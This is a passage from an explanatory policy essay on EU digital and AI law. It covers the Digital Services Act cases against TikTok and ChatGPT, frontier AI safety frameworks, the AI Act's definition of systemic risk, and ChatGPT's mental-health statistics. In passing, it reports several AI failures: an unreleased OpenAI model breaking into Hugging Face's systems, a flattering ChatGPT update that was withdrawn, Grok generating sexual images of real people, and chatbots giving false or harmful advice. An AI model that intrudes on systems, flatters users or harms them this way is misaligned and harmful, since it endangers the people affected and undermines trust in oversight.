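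The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to find, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, but the Commission considers it ineffective. The company called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commission officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no regulator elsewhere that had done so.

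Amnesty International had reached similar conclusions in two studies of the feed, and had heard from young people and bereaved parents about its effects. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) draws on that work to argue for clear, binding rules on design. A general rule would spare the Commission from arguing the same point against each platform. It would also be less precise, because a feature that harms users of one service may be harmless on another.

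Both sets of findings on the feed are still preliminary. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and the Act sets no deadline for one. In July 2026, the Commission also made preliminary findings of addictive design against Instagram and Facebook. It has yet to win such a case, so nobody knows whether the courts will accept its reasoning.

### Does the Act cover a conversation?

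When the Commission announced its first designations in 2023, one of its officials thought systems such as ChatGPT were more likely to fall under future AI legislation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. But on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first chatbot to receive the label. ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU, compared with 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search.

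Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this step in February. The Act's definition of a search engine covers services that return results "in any format", so a written answer can count as well as a list of links. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web. According to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026), OpenAI did not contest that description.

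News reports disagree about when the new duties start. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* gives OpenAI four months but puts the deadline at the end of November, only three months after the designation. The European Commission's own statement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, sets the deadline as "by January 2027". OpenAI therefore still has a few weeks to prepare, and its search function has kept growing. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users for the six months to the end of September 2026, about 41% of the EU's population and 54% more than a year earlier.

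It is less clear what OpenAI has to assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relies on a Politico report that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. The Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. Earlier designations give this narrow reading some support. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages, and WhatsApp because 51.7 million people in the EU use Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers.

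Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for reading Article 34 more broadly, because it covers a service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. Even if chat isn't covered, they argue, OpenAI would have to examine how the underlying model's design and training affect the information that search users receive. The Commission has said that it can investigate "any related system" where applicable, but not whether that includes chat.

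On the narrow reading, whether OpenAI has to assess the risk of a mistake could depend on whether ChatGPT happened to search the web. ChatGPT automatically searches for some questions and answers others from its training. Suppose two people ask about the safe interval between painkillers, and ChatGPT searches for only one of them. If both get the same wrong advice and damage their livers, OpenAI would have to assess only the risk to the person whose question triggered a search. It could even reduce the number of risky answers covered by the Act by making ChatGPT search less often.

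The broader reading seems better. Snapchat's messages are a weak precedent because they are conversations between people, separate from the public part of the service. In ChatGPT the same model writes both kinds of answer, often in the same conversation. A change that made the model more flattering, like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2025, would affect both.

Rules written for feeds and lists of links are also awkward to apply to a chatbot. Very large services must offer at least one version of their recommender that does not profile the user. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that OpenAI could comply by letting people switch off ChatGPT's memory of past sessions. But a user may reveal their job, an illness and a political opinion in a single session, and ChatGPT will use them in its answers. Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to check. Researchers can look at public posts on a social network,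 but most chatbot conversations are private, so researchers will depend far more on data from OpenAI.

### A risk that the Act never defines

The Act lists four categories of systemic risk but gives no general definition. It doesn't require the harm to be collective or irreversible, two of the features that Hacker and colleagues look for. The Commission treats unsafe goods on an online marketplace as a systemic risk, although the harm may only be the sum of injuries to individual buyers.

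This makes it hard for companies to know how thorough they have to be. For example, Article 34 does not mention night-time use, so TikTok could complain that it learned what the Commission expected only after the investigation. Guidance is accumulating slowly. The Commission and national regulators published their first joint report on the systemic risks of large services in November 2025, and each final decision will add more guidance.

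Supporters can reply that a tighter definition would soon have gone out of date. The Act became law in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers could hardly have listed the risks of a product that was not yet public. Supporters can also point out that the threshold is clear, so a company and the Commission seldom need to argue over whether the company has to look for serious risks, even if they disagree about what counts as one.

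Vagueness does more damage when the enforcer has political reasons to be strict or lenient. *Searching for Answers* points out that the Commission is a political body and the only enforcer of these duties, while the United States is threatening to retaliate against EU rules for technology companies. If the Commission dropped a case during trade negotiations, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the evidence had been weak. The article suggests that independent oversight might help.

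### Companies that assess themselves

Under the Act, a company writes its own risk assessment and chooses the auditor who checks it. It has an obvious reason to describe its risks as small, and also a legal one, because the Commission can use the assessment against it. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the rabbit-hole problems in its assessments, but that in the Commission's view it had neither analysed them properly nor set appropriate safeguards. A company that reads about this case might decide to put less in its own assessment.

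A platform that writes down too little about its risks can be fined. In July 2025 the Commission objected that the shopping platform Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. Investigators posing as customers found that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess these risks properly. If fines like this are frequent enough, leaving out a risk will cost platforms more than admitting it.

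The audits have a less encouraging record. The Commission opened its case against Temu about a month after the duties began to apply, before the first annual audit was due. TikTok has had to undergo yearly audits since 2023. If the Commission is right that TikTok ignored how long minors use the app at night, either the auditors missed this or TikTok did not act on what they told it.

Outside researchers might fill the gap, but few have obtained data so far. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and that the applicants had withdrawn six. The detailed rules for such applications had taken effect only that October, so the low numbers may be due more to the procedure being new than to a flaw in the idea of relying on outside researchers.

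Nobody has proposed a convincing alternative to self-assessment. A regulator can't run 28 services, and only the company can see every user's behaviour and test a new design. The company should therefore do the measuring, but someone with no stake in the result should decide what it measures. The Commission's complaint about night-time use is a step in that direction. Regulators would help more by publishing such indicators before companies write their assessments.

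Enforcement is also slow. Temu's fine came almost exactly two years after its designation, and the main TikTok case has been running for more than two and a half years, but a flaw such as ChatGPT's flattery can appear and disappear within days. The duty to assess major new functions before release is better suited to sudden changes. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. The Commission opened a case the same month, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the reward scheme from the EU.

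By September 2026 the Commission had fined three companies a total of about €870 million under the Act. It fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million, and the social network X €120 million, partly over its advertising archive. These cases concerned illegal goods and transparency. None required the Commission to show that an ordinary design feature can seriously harm people who use it every day, so the TikTok decision will be a more demanding test.

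### Services below the threshold

A service with few users can harm more people than a much larger one. If 45 million people use a platform that gravely harms one user in 100,000, it has 450 victims. A platform with two million users that gravely harms one in 1,000 has 2,000 victims, but it is too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties to apply.

Small differences in counting can also decide whether a service is designated. Roblox, a gaming service popular with children, declared 46.6 million monthly EU users when the Commission designated it. A fall of less than 4% would put Roblox below the threshold and, if it lasted a year, end its designation, but the service would be no safer for a child who still plays. Stripchat, an adult video service, lost its designation this way in May 2025. Companies supply these counts themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing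 the method.

Defenders of the threshold reply that smaller services still have duties. They must deal with reports of illegal content, and all but the smallest platforms must protect minors. National regulators enforce most of these rules, some more actively than others. Germany's regulator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year.

Cost is another reason for a threshold. *Searching for Answers* cites estimates of between $150 million and €260 million for a large platform to comply, the lower one from the research arm of a technology trade association. At €260 million a year, compliance would cost about €1.60 for each EU user that ChatGPT's search function had at designation, but €130 per user for a platform with two million users. A small platform would presumably spend much less in total, but the work of assessing a recommender doesn't shrink in proportion to the number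 of users.

These replies justify lighter duties for most small services, but not ignoring a small service that has a known and serious problem. The Act could keep the automatic threshold and also let the Commission designate smaller services when there is evidence of a high rate of grave harm. That would cover the platform with 2,000 victims, but it would also lead to more disputes over which services belong on the list.

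The threshold also measures a service's share of the EU population as a whole, so it can miss one that dominates a single country. A chat app that every adult in Estonia used would have little more than a million users, far below 45 million, yet a fault in it could disrupt an Estonian election. The lawmakers' argument about effects on society applies to that app at least as well as to one that reaches a tenth of people in every EU country.

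Finally, the Act counts users one service at a time. If fifty apps with two million EU users each run on the same language model, a flaw in the model can reach up to 100 million people even though none of the apps counts as very large. The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that develop such models, but it identifies the riskiest models mainly by what they can do.

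## The case for reserving the strictest scrutiny for severe new capabilities: company frameworks and the AI Act

AI developers' own safety policies also focus on what models can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and the company must add safeguards. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon crosses the threshold regardless of how many people use it.

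Defenders of this approach can agree that ordinary harms matter. They think a company should reserve its strictest scrutiny for a few possible catastrophes, mainly because nobody can undo a catastrophe, while companies and courts can correct ordinary harms as they appear.

### Why catastrophes might come first

Suppose a company learns of the dosage error from the first 100 injuries and takes a week to correct the advice. At 8,000 injuries a year, about 150 more people suffer liver damage during that week, bringing the total to about 250. If a terrorist uses a model's advice to release an engineered virus, correcting the model a week later does not help the people who have already caught it.

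This difference can change which risk is worse. If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that killed five million people, each of whom lost 40 years of life, the expected loss would be 20,000 years of life annually. That is a quarter of the 80,000 years lost to the dosage error if nobody corrects it, but eight times the 2,500 years lost if the company corrects it after 250 injuries.

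The argument depends on the company noticing the injuries. If nobody connects them with the assistant for five years, 40,000 people suffer liver damage. The argument also depends on the chance of a pandemic, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected loss from the pandemic would be slightly smaller than the loss from the corrected dosage error.

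Expert attention is also scarce, and the strictest safeguards can delay a company's work. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. The danger was real, because another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a company could not stop training every time it found a common fault in a chatbot.

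Defenders can add that product, consumer and health laws already cover ordinary injuries, and that courts can compensate a patient for a damaged liver in a way they could not compensate for millions of deaths. But these laws have gaps when it comes to chatbots. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but lawyers may dispute whether that covers a wrong answer. EU medical device rules apply to software that its maker intends for medical use, and the maker of a general chatbot can usually say it did not intend that.

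There is also a reason to pay less attention to the number of users when the danger is deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to build a weapon will look for a capable model, even if few people use it. The victims of the dosage error weren't looking for bad advice, so their number depends on how many people use the assistant.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this high threshold so that the worst risks would receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

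OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability could lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* Tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* The harm could reach the level in the definition.
4. *Net new.* People could not already bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.
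5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

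OpenAI's definition of severe harm adds up harm across people, so a company could use it to justify much wider scrutiny. The dosage error gravely injures 8,000 people a year, which already meets the definition's threshold of "thousands". The confirmation screen might also qualify, because it takes up about 9.7 billion hours of users' time a year, worth more than $200 billion at $21 an hour, although OpenAI probably didn't mean to count lost leisure.

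The tests for novelty and suddenness are the main reason such harms are excluded. People could find wrong medical advice on websites in 2021, so OpenAI could argue that the dosage error is not new. A critic could answer that no website gave the same wrong advice to 800 million people, and the test does mention scale. Whether the harm is irremediable depends on what counts as the outcome. The damage to each liver is permanent, but the company can prevent most of the 8,000 injuries by correcting the advice in time.

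The novelty test also excludes more harm than a test that counts only attributable harm. If 5,000 of the 8,000 victims would have found equally bad advice elsewhere, 3,000 injuries are still attributable to the assistant. Under the novelty test, OpenAI could disregard all 8,000 if people could already have suffered the same harm on the same scale without advanced AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI can't set a threshold for a danger it hasn't thought of, and a danger it can't measure fails one of the tests, however grave it is. OpenAI does have a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that fail the tests but might still contribute to severe harm. These include nuclear capabilities and the ability to undermine safeguards.

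OpenAI may soon change its tests. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the April 2025 framework when it confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### How persuasion left the framework and came back

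The original 2023 framework also tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI removed this category in April 2025, although some of its recent models had reached "medium" risk in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new version also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings.

OpenAI's two reasons were that persuasion did not fit the new criteria and that many of its risks "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion to other parts of the company's work, such as limits on political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave.

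OpenAI uses the societal nature of persuasion as a reason to handle it outside its strictest process. This reasoning has some force, because tests of a model's ability can't distinguish good persuasion from bad. A model that is good at persuading people to stop smoking may be equally good at persuading them to join a fraud. Investigators can learn more by looking for hundreds of accounts spreading the same false story than from these tests. But the Digital Services Act requires large services to assess effects on elections partly because those effects concern society as a whole.

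Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. The change can happen over many conversations, as long as it could reasonably lead to more expected harm "at severe scale", so the level could include small effects that build up. The category remains in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026.

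Google DeepMind (2026) calls the new level exploratory and says it has tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. Its study measured people's attitudes and behaviour in a baseline without AI, after conversations in which the model was explicitly instructed to steer them, and after conversations in which it was not. Experiments like these can detect shifts too small for any one participant to notice. However, the level applies to misuse. If a company accidentally released a chatbot that encouraged users' bad ideas, nobody would be misusing it, even if it changed more minds than a propaganda campaign.

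Google DeepMind's policy shares other limits with OpenAI's. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, is positive about several of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability. Anthropic (2026) also describes its policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, so none of the three companies' strictest policies focuses mainly on ordinary harm at scale.

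OpenAI brought persuasion back into its plans in May 2026, when it announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The document is meant to show how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and with the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act. It covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

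The new document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The older framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or at least 200 times as much economic damage. But the lower bar is less useful for common faults because it applies to a single incident. If a chatbot's advice led to 8,000 deaths in separate homes over a year, OpenAI could count them as 8,000 incidents of one death each. The document gives the 50 deaths only as an example of severe harm, so the company could still include such cases.

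### What reach does in the AI Act

The AI Act (2024) generally requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to meet requirements on transparency and copyright. General-purpose models are those that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. If a model has "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

The Act defines its term in Article 3(65). A systemic risk must meet three conditions:

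1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, as when many companies build products on the same model.

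Under the AI Act, wide reach can make a risk's impact on the market significant, but the risk must also be tied to advanced capabilities to count as systemic. A familiar fault that harms a hundred million people may therefore not qualify, though it could easily be a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act.

The AI Act identifies advanced models mainly by the computation used to train them. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whether or not anyone uses the finished model. Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would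 take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

Hacker and colleagues warn that this test may miss smaller models built deeply into important services, while catching large ones that hardly affect society. They also point out that computation has become a poorer guide to ability, because improvements in efficiency and reinforcement learning let developers achieve with a modest amount of computation what used to require far more.

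The European Commission can also designate a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including two measures of reach. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The other is reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

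Counting business users is a poor way to estimate how many people a flaw could harm. Fifty popular apps that share a model count as only fifty business users, even if 100 million people use them. Ten thousand small law firms could meet the threshold even if far fewer people used the model. The Commission could also look at end-users, but it would still have to deal with the definition of systemic risk, which Hacker and colleagues say remains tied to the most advanced models.

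That tie creates what they call a "moving target problem". As other models improve, one that used to be among the most advanced may stop qualifying even though its risks haven't changed. Suppose a company keeps an older model as the free default for 500 million people while its rivals release much better ones. The older model's faults still harm the same people. The presumption based on training computation offers some protection, since that amount doesn't shrink as a model ages.

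Hacker and colleagues also criticise the condition about the EU market. If lawyers interpret it commercially, the loss of a small newspaper might hardly count, however much it harmed the town. The authors prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of what makes up the EU market, because European law creates that market and protects those rights within it, but they admit that the wording doesn't settle the matter.

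### Four named risks and a longer list

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with these rules. During the negotiations, its drafters disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms such as discrimination. Those harms might affect more people immediately, but giving them equal attention would leave companies less certain about their costs.

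As a compromise, the Code names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other possible systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. The Code lists characteristics that can make a risk more serious, including whether it depends on a model's capabilities or reach, how quickly the harm happens, whether the harm compounds, how hard it is to reverse, and whether a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

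This longer list would give an assessor several reasons to investigate the closed newsroom, because the harm depends on reach, compounds as councils go unwatched, and is hard to reverse. But these characteristics only contribute to a finding of systemic risk. The risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much older model could have summarised local news well enough to draw readers away.

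Hacker and colleagues call the result a "fundamental rights gap". The Code lists discrimination and false answers elsewhere, among things companies should consider, but not among the four named risks. A company with limited time will probably start with the four risks it knows it must answer for.

### Three readings of "specific"

Much depends on what it means for a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possible readings, with quite different results:

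| What must be specific to advanced models | Help with biological weapons | False answers | Discrimination at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of risk | Probably excluded, because older models also pose some risk | Excluded | Excluded |
| A significantly higher level of risk | Included if advanced models help much more | Doubtful | Probably included, according to Hacker and colleagues |
| Capabilities that advanced models have, even if older ones share them | Included | Included | Included |

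If the Act covered only new types of risk, it would exclude many of the dangers that lawmakers wanted it to cover, because older models could already produce some disinformation and give some help to hackers. A test based on shared capabilities would be too broad. Almost every general-purpose model can write text, so almost any harm from text would count as specific to advanced models.

Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be broader, but conclude that it requires a significantly higher level of risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so it makes sense to compare amounts of risk. The Code and the Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as more advanced than the ability to produce text or images.

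Even on this reading, an assessor has to choose whether to compare the risk to each user or the total harm. Suppose an older assistant gravely harms one in 100,000 of its 100 million users, while a newer one gravely harms one in 400,000 of its 1.2 billion users. The newer assistant poses a quarter of the risk to each user but harms 3,000 people instead of 1,000, so whether its level of risk is lower or higher depends on the measure.

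The AI Act's Recital 110, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes in full, gives some support for looking at total harm. It states that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach", and its examples include the spread of false or discriminatory content. But a recital can't override the Act's definition of systemic risk, and an increase in risk caused by better marketing would hardly be specific to a model's capabilities. The better argument is that people use and trust a model more because it is more capable.

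### False answers

The Digital Services Act covers false answers from a very large platform or search engine if they could affect a protected interest. For example, an invented claim about a candidate may threaten an election, and a false accusation may violate someone's rights. The company doesn't have to show that an advanced model makes such mistakes more often.

The frequency of mistakes matters under the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-3.5 invented information in 40% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%. Specialised legal tools had error rates of 17% and 33%. If newer models make fewer mistakes, false answers look less like a risk specific to advanced models, even though they remain common.

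GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current models. How often a model gives false answers depends both on how much it knows and on whether, when it can't answer correctly, it guesses or says it doesn't know.

Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses in 60% of those cases, it gives 24 false answers, while one that guesses in 5% gives two. If the first model knew more and failed on only ten questions, but still guessed 60% of the time, it would give six. An assessor needs to know both how often a model lacks the answer and how often it then guesses.

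Developers can presumably train a model to guess less often, for example by rewarding it for admitting ignorance. If so, the rate of false answers depends partly on training choices that have little to do with how advanced the model is. That weakens the case for calling false answers a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, but it also gives more reason to ask companies to reduce such answers.

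Hacker and colleagues see one way, at best "a narrow road", to bring false answers under the AI Act. An advanced model may make fewer mistakes but present them more convincingly, with sources that look right and are wrong. If one in 100 answers from an older model is false and users believe half of the false ones, they are misled five times in 1,000 answers. If a newer model is wrong half as often but users believe nine out of ten of its mistakes, they are misled 4.5 times in 1,000. The newer model is still slightly safer in this example, but it would not be if users also acted on its advice more often.

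### Discrimination at scale

A biased recruitment tool can reject people from the same group at thousands of companies. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large social network whose algorithm shows women fewer job advertisements would have to assess the risk, whether or not the algorithm is advanced.

Hacker and colleagues think discrimination can also be a systemic risk under the AI Act. They cite research in which additional training reduced some explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias increased with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. An implicitly biased model might never insult older workers but still describe them as less suitable for a job. Results from other studies are mixed, so it isn't clear that advanced models discriminate more.

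Hacker and colleagues add that companies use advanced models for more purposes and people trust them more, so a bias of the same size can do more damage. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on reach and trust as much as capability. It applies just as well to false answers, yet they are much more doubtful about including those. Either wider use helps make both risks specific to advanced models, or the case for including discrimination rests mainly on the mixed evidence about bias.

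Discrimination may meet the condition about the EU market more easily than a false birthday or an invented quotation, because a biased hiring tool can keep capable people out of work and a biased credit model can stop a good business from borrowing. A company that wanted to exclude discrimination would therefore do better to argue that older models are just as biased.

### When both laws apply

A company that builds a general-purpose model into a very large platform or search engine may fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that follows the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties, so that it doesn't have to do the same work twice. The presumption doesn't hold if significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

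ChatGPT could test this arrangement once its stricter duties under the Digital Services Act begin in January 2027. OpenAI might argue that an assessment of ChatGPT's effects on elections and health covers the same risks in the model behind it. That argument would be harder to make about a model's ability to help someone design a virus, because an ordinary review of a search engine would hardly test for that.

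The two laws could also leave a gap. On the narrow reading of ChatGPT's designation, the Digital Services Act doesn't cover wrong painkiller advice that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. The AI Act may not cover the advice either, because giving a wrong dose is hardly specific to the most advanced models. The gap would largely close if the Commission accepted Vermeulen and Lemoine's argument that chat can be a "related system" of the search service.

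Hacker and colleagues argue that companies should examine how a model and a platform affect each other, as well as assessing each separately. For instance, a search engine's reach can turn a model's occasional error into a widespread belief, and a recommendation algorithm can direct biased content towards the people it harms most. Recital 118 makes sense only if the Digital Services Act assessment includes these combined effects.

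The Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to amend the AI Act, would rely even more on the Digital Services Act. According to Hacker and colleagues, one of its recitals would leave advance investigations of these combined services entirely to the Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. That might spare a company from answering the same questions twice, but those officials would need enough technical knowledge to recognise dangers in a model that have little to do with search or social media.

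### Familiar harms that no test catches

The main objection to reserving scrutiny for severe new capabilities is that familiar harms can affect millions of people without triggering it. Hacker and colleagues point to image models that put real people's faces on sexual images, which doesn't require frontier technology. When Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, produced such images at scale, combining a common capability with a large platform made the abuse far easier to commit.

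Applying a threshold to each risk separately can also miss a large total harm. Suppose an assistant has 100 faults, each fault gravely harms 500 people a year, and nobody is harmed by more than one. No fault would meet a threshold of thousands of victims, but together they would gravely harm 50,000 people a year.

Requiring a harm to be sudden or impossible to remedy makes slow damage especially easy to miss. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reviewed 86 academic documents and identified 13 categories of systemic risk, including damage to democracy, the economy and the environment. It found that these risks tend to build up over time and rarely have a single source. The review shows that a list of four risks omits much of what academics worry about, but it doesn't assess how plausible those worries are, so it can't show that companies have chosen the wrong risks.

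Defenders can reply that adding all 13 categories would weaken protection against the worst risks. If a company has 40 specialists for four risks, each risk gets ten. If it spread them evenly over 13 categories, each would get about three. An expert in biological weapons also can't easily switch to studying local newspapers.

Widening the category might also weaken the consequences attached to it. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the company applied the same label to every biased answer or misleading summary, it would soon have to ignore the rule to keep working. Managers who were used to ignoring the rule might also ignore it when a model could help someone start a pandemic.

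This is a good reason to reserve the power to halt development for a small number of dangers, but not to leave the rest to whatever ordinary law covers. Most chatbot uses fall outside the high-risk activities for which the AI Act requires detailed risk management. A patient may also never learn that an assistant's wrong answer damaged their liver. OpenAI works on less severe harms too, but the Preparedness Framework's published thresholds and its rule against releasing a model without adequate safeguards don't apply to them.

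Hacker and colleagues suggest that lawmakers define systemic risk separately from deciding which companies must carry the heaviest duties. The law could recognise that an older or smaller model can cause systemic harm, but still limit the heaviest duties to models above a threshold of computation or ability. This limit could spare small companies or concentrate enforcement, without implying that every model below the threshold is safe. A regulator could then call the dosage error a systemic risk without requiring the company to treat it like help with a biological weapon.

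## Does a low rate among many users show that the system caused harm?

The dosage error example states that the assistant injured people, but real figures are harder to interpret. They usually show how often something worrying appears in people's conversations with a chatbot, and it might have happened without the chatbot. This is the first point on which the four positions disagree. Supporters of full aggregation need an estimate of the harm the chatbot caused before they can add it up, while people who would reserve the strictest scrutiny for new capabilities may see little need for one.

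### Counting people in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates what percentage of users show signs of acute distress while using ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these percentages into numbers of people, noting that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | Number of people, out of 800 million users |
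|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs for users, explicit or implicit signs for messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the last column would count them twice.

These are numbers of people in distress, not of people ChatGPT has harmed. The 560,000 could include someone whose psychosis began years before ChatGPT existed, someone ChatGPT persuades to see a doctor, and someone whose delusions it makes worse. Only the last belongs in an estimate of the harm ChatGPT causes.

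Any group of 800 million people will include many who are seriously ill. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, or about 2.7 million people in a random group of that size. Most of them would not have an emergency in a given week, and many who did would not tell a chatbot.

Suicidal planning is also common. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them spent four to eight weeks of the year planning, about 0.11% to 0.22% of adults would be doing so in any given week. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is within that range.

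OpenAI's rates are not obviously higher than we would expect without ChatGPT, but this comparison is far too rough to rule out harm. Users aren't a random sample of the population, and people in distress may be unusually likely or unlikely to seek out a chatbot. If ChatGPT had caused just 1% of the 560,000 cases, it would have harmed 5,600 people, but the rate without it would have been 0.0693% instead of 0.07%, a difference no population survey could detect.

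OpenAI also warns about false positives. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, it will detect 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flag 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of the people it flags have the disease.

The same problem affects a system that screens chats for signs of psychosis. Suppose 400,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show such signs. If the system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it will flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 wrongly. The total is about 560,000, the same as in the table, but more than two-fifths of those people were flagged wrongly, and the system missed 80,000 others. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the system's error rates, so readers can't correct for them.

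OpenAI has not replaced these estimates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. Applying the old rate for psychosis and mania to the 1.2 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week would give 840,000 people a week. That calculation assumes that neither the users nor ChatGPT has changed since 2025, which is unlikely.

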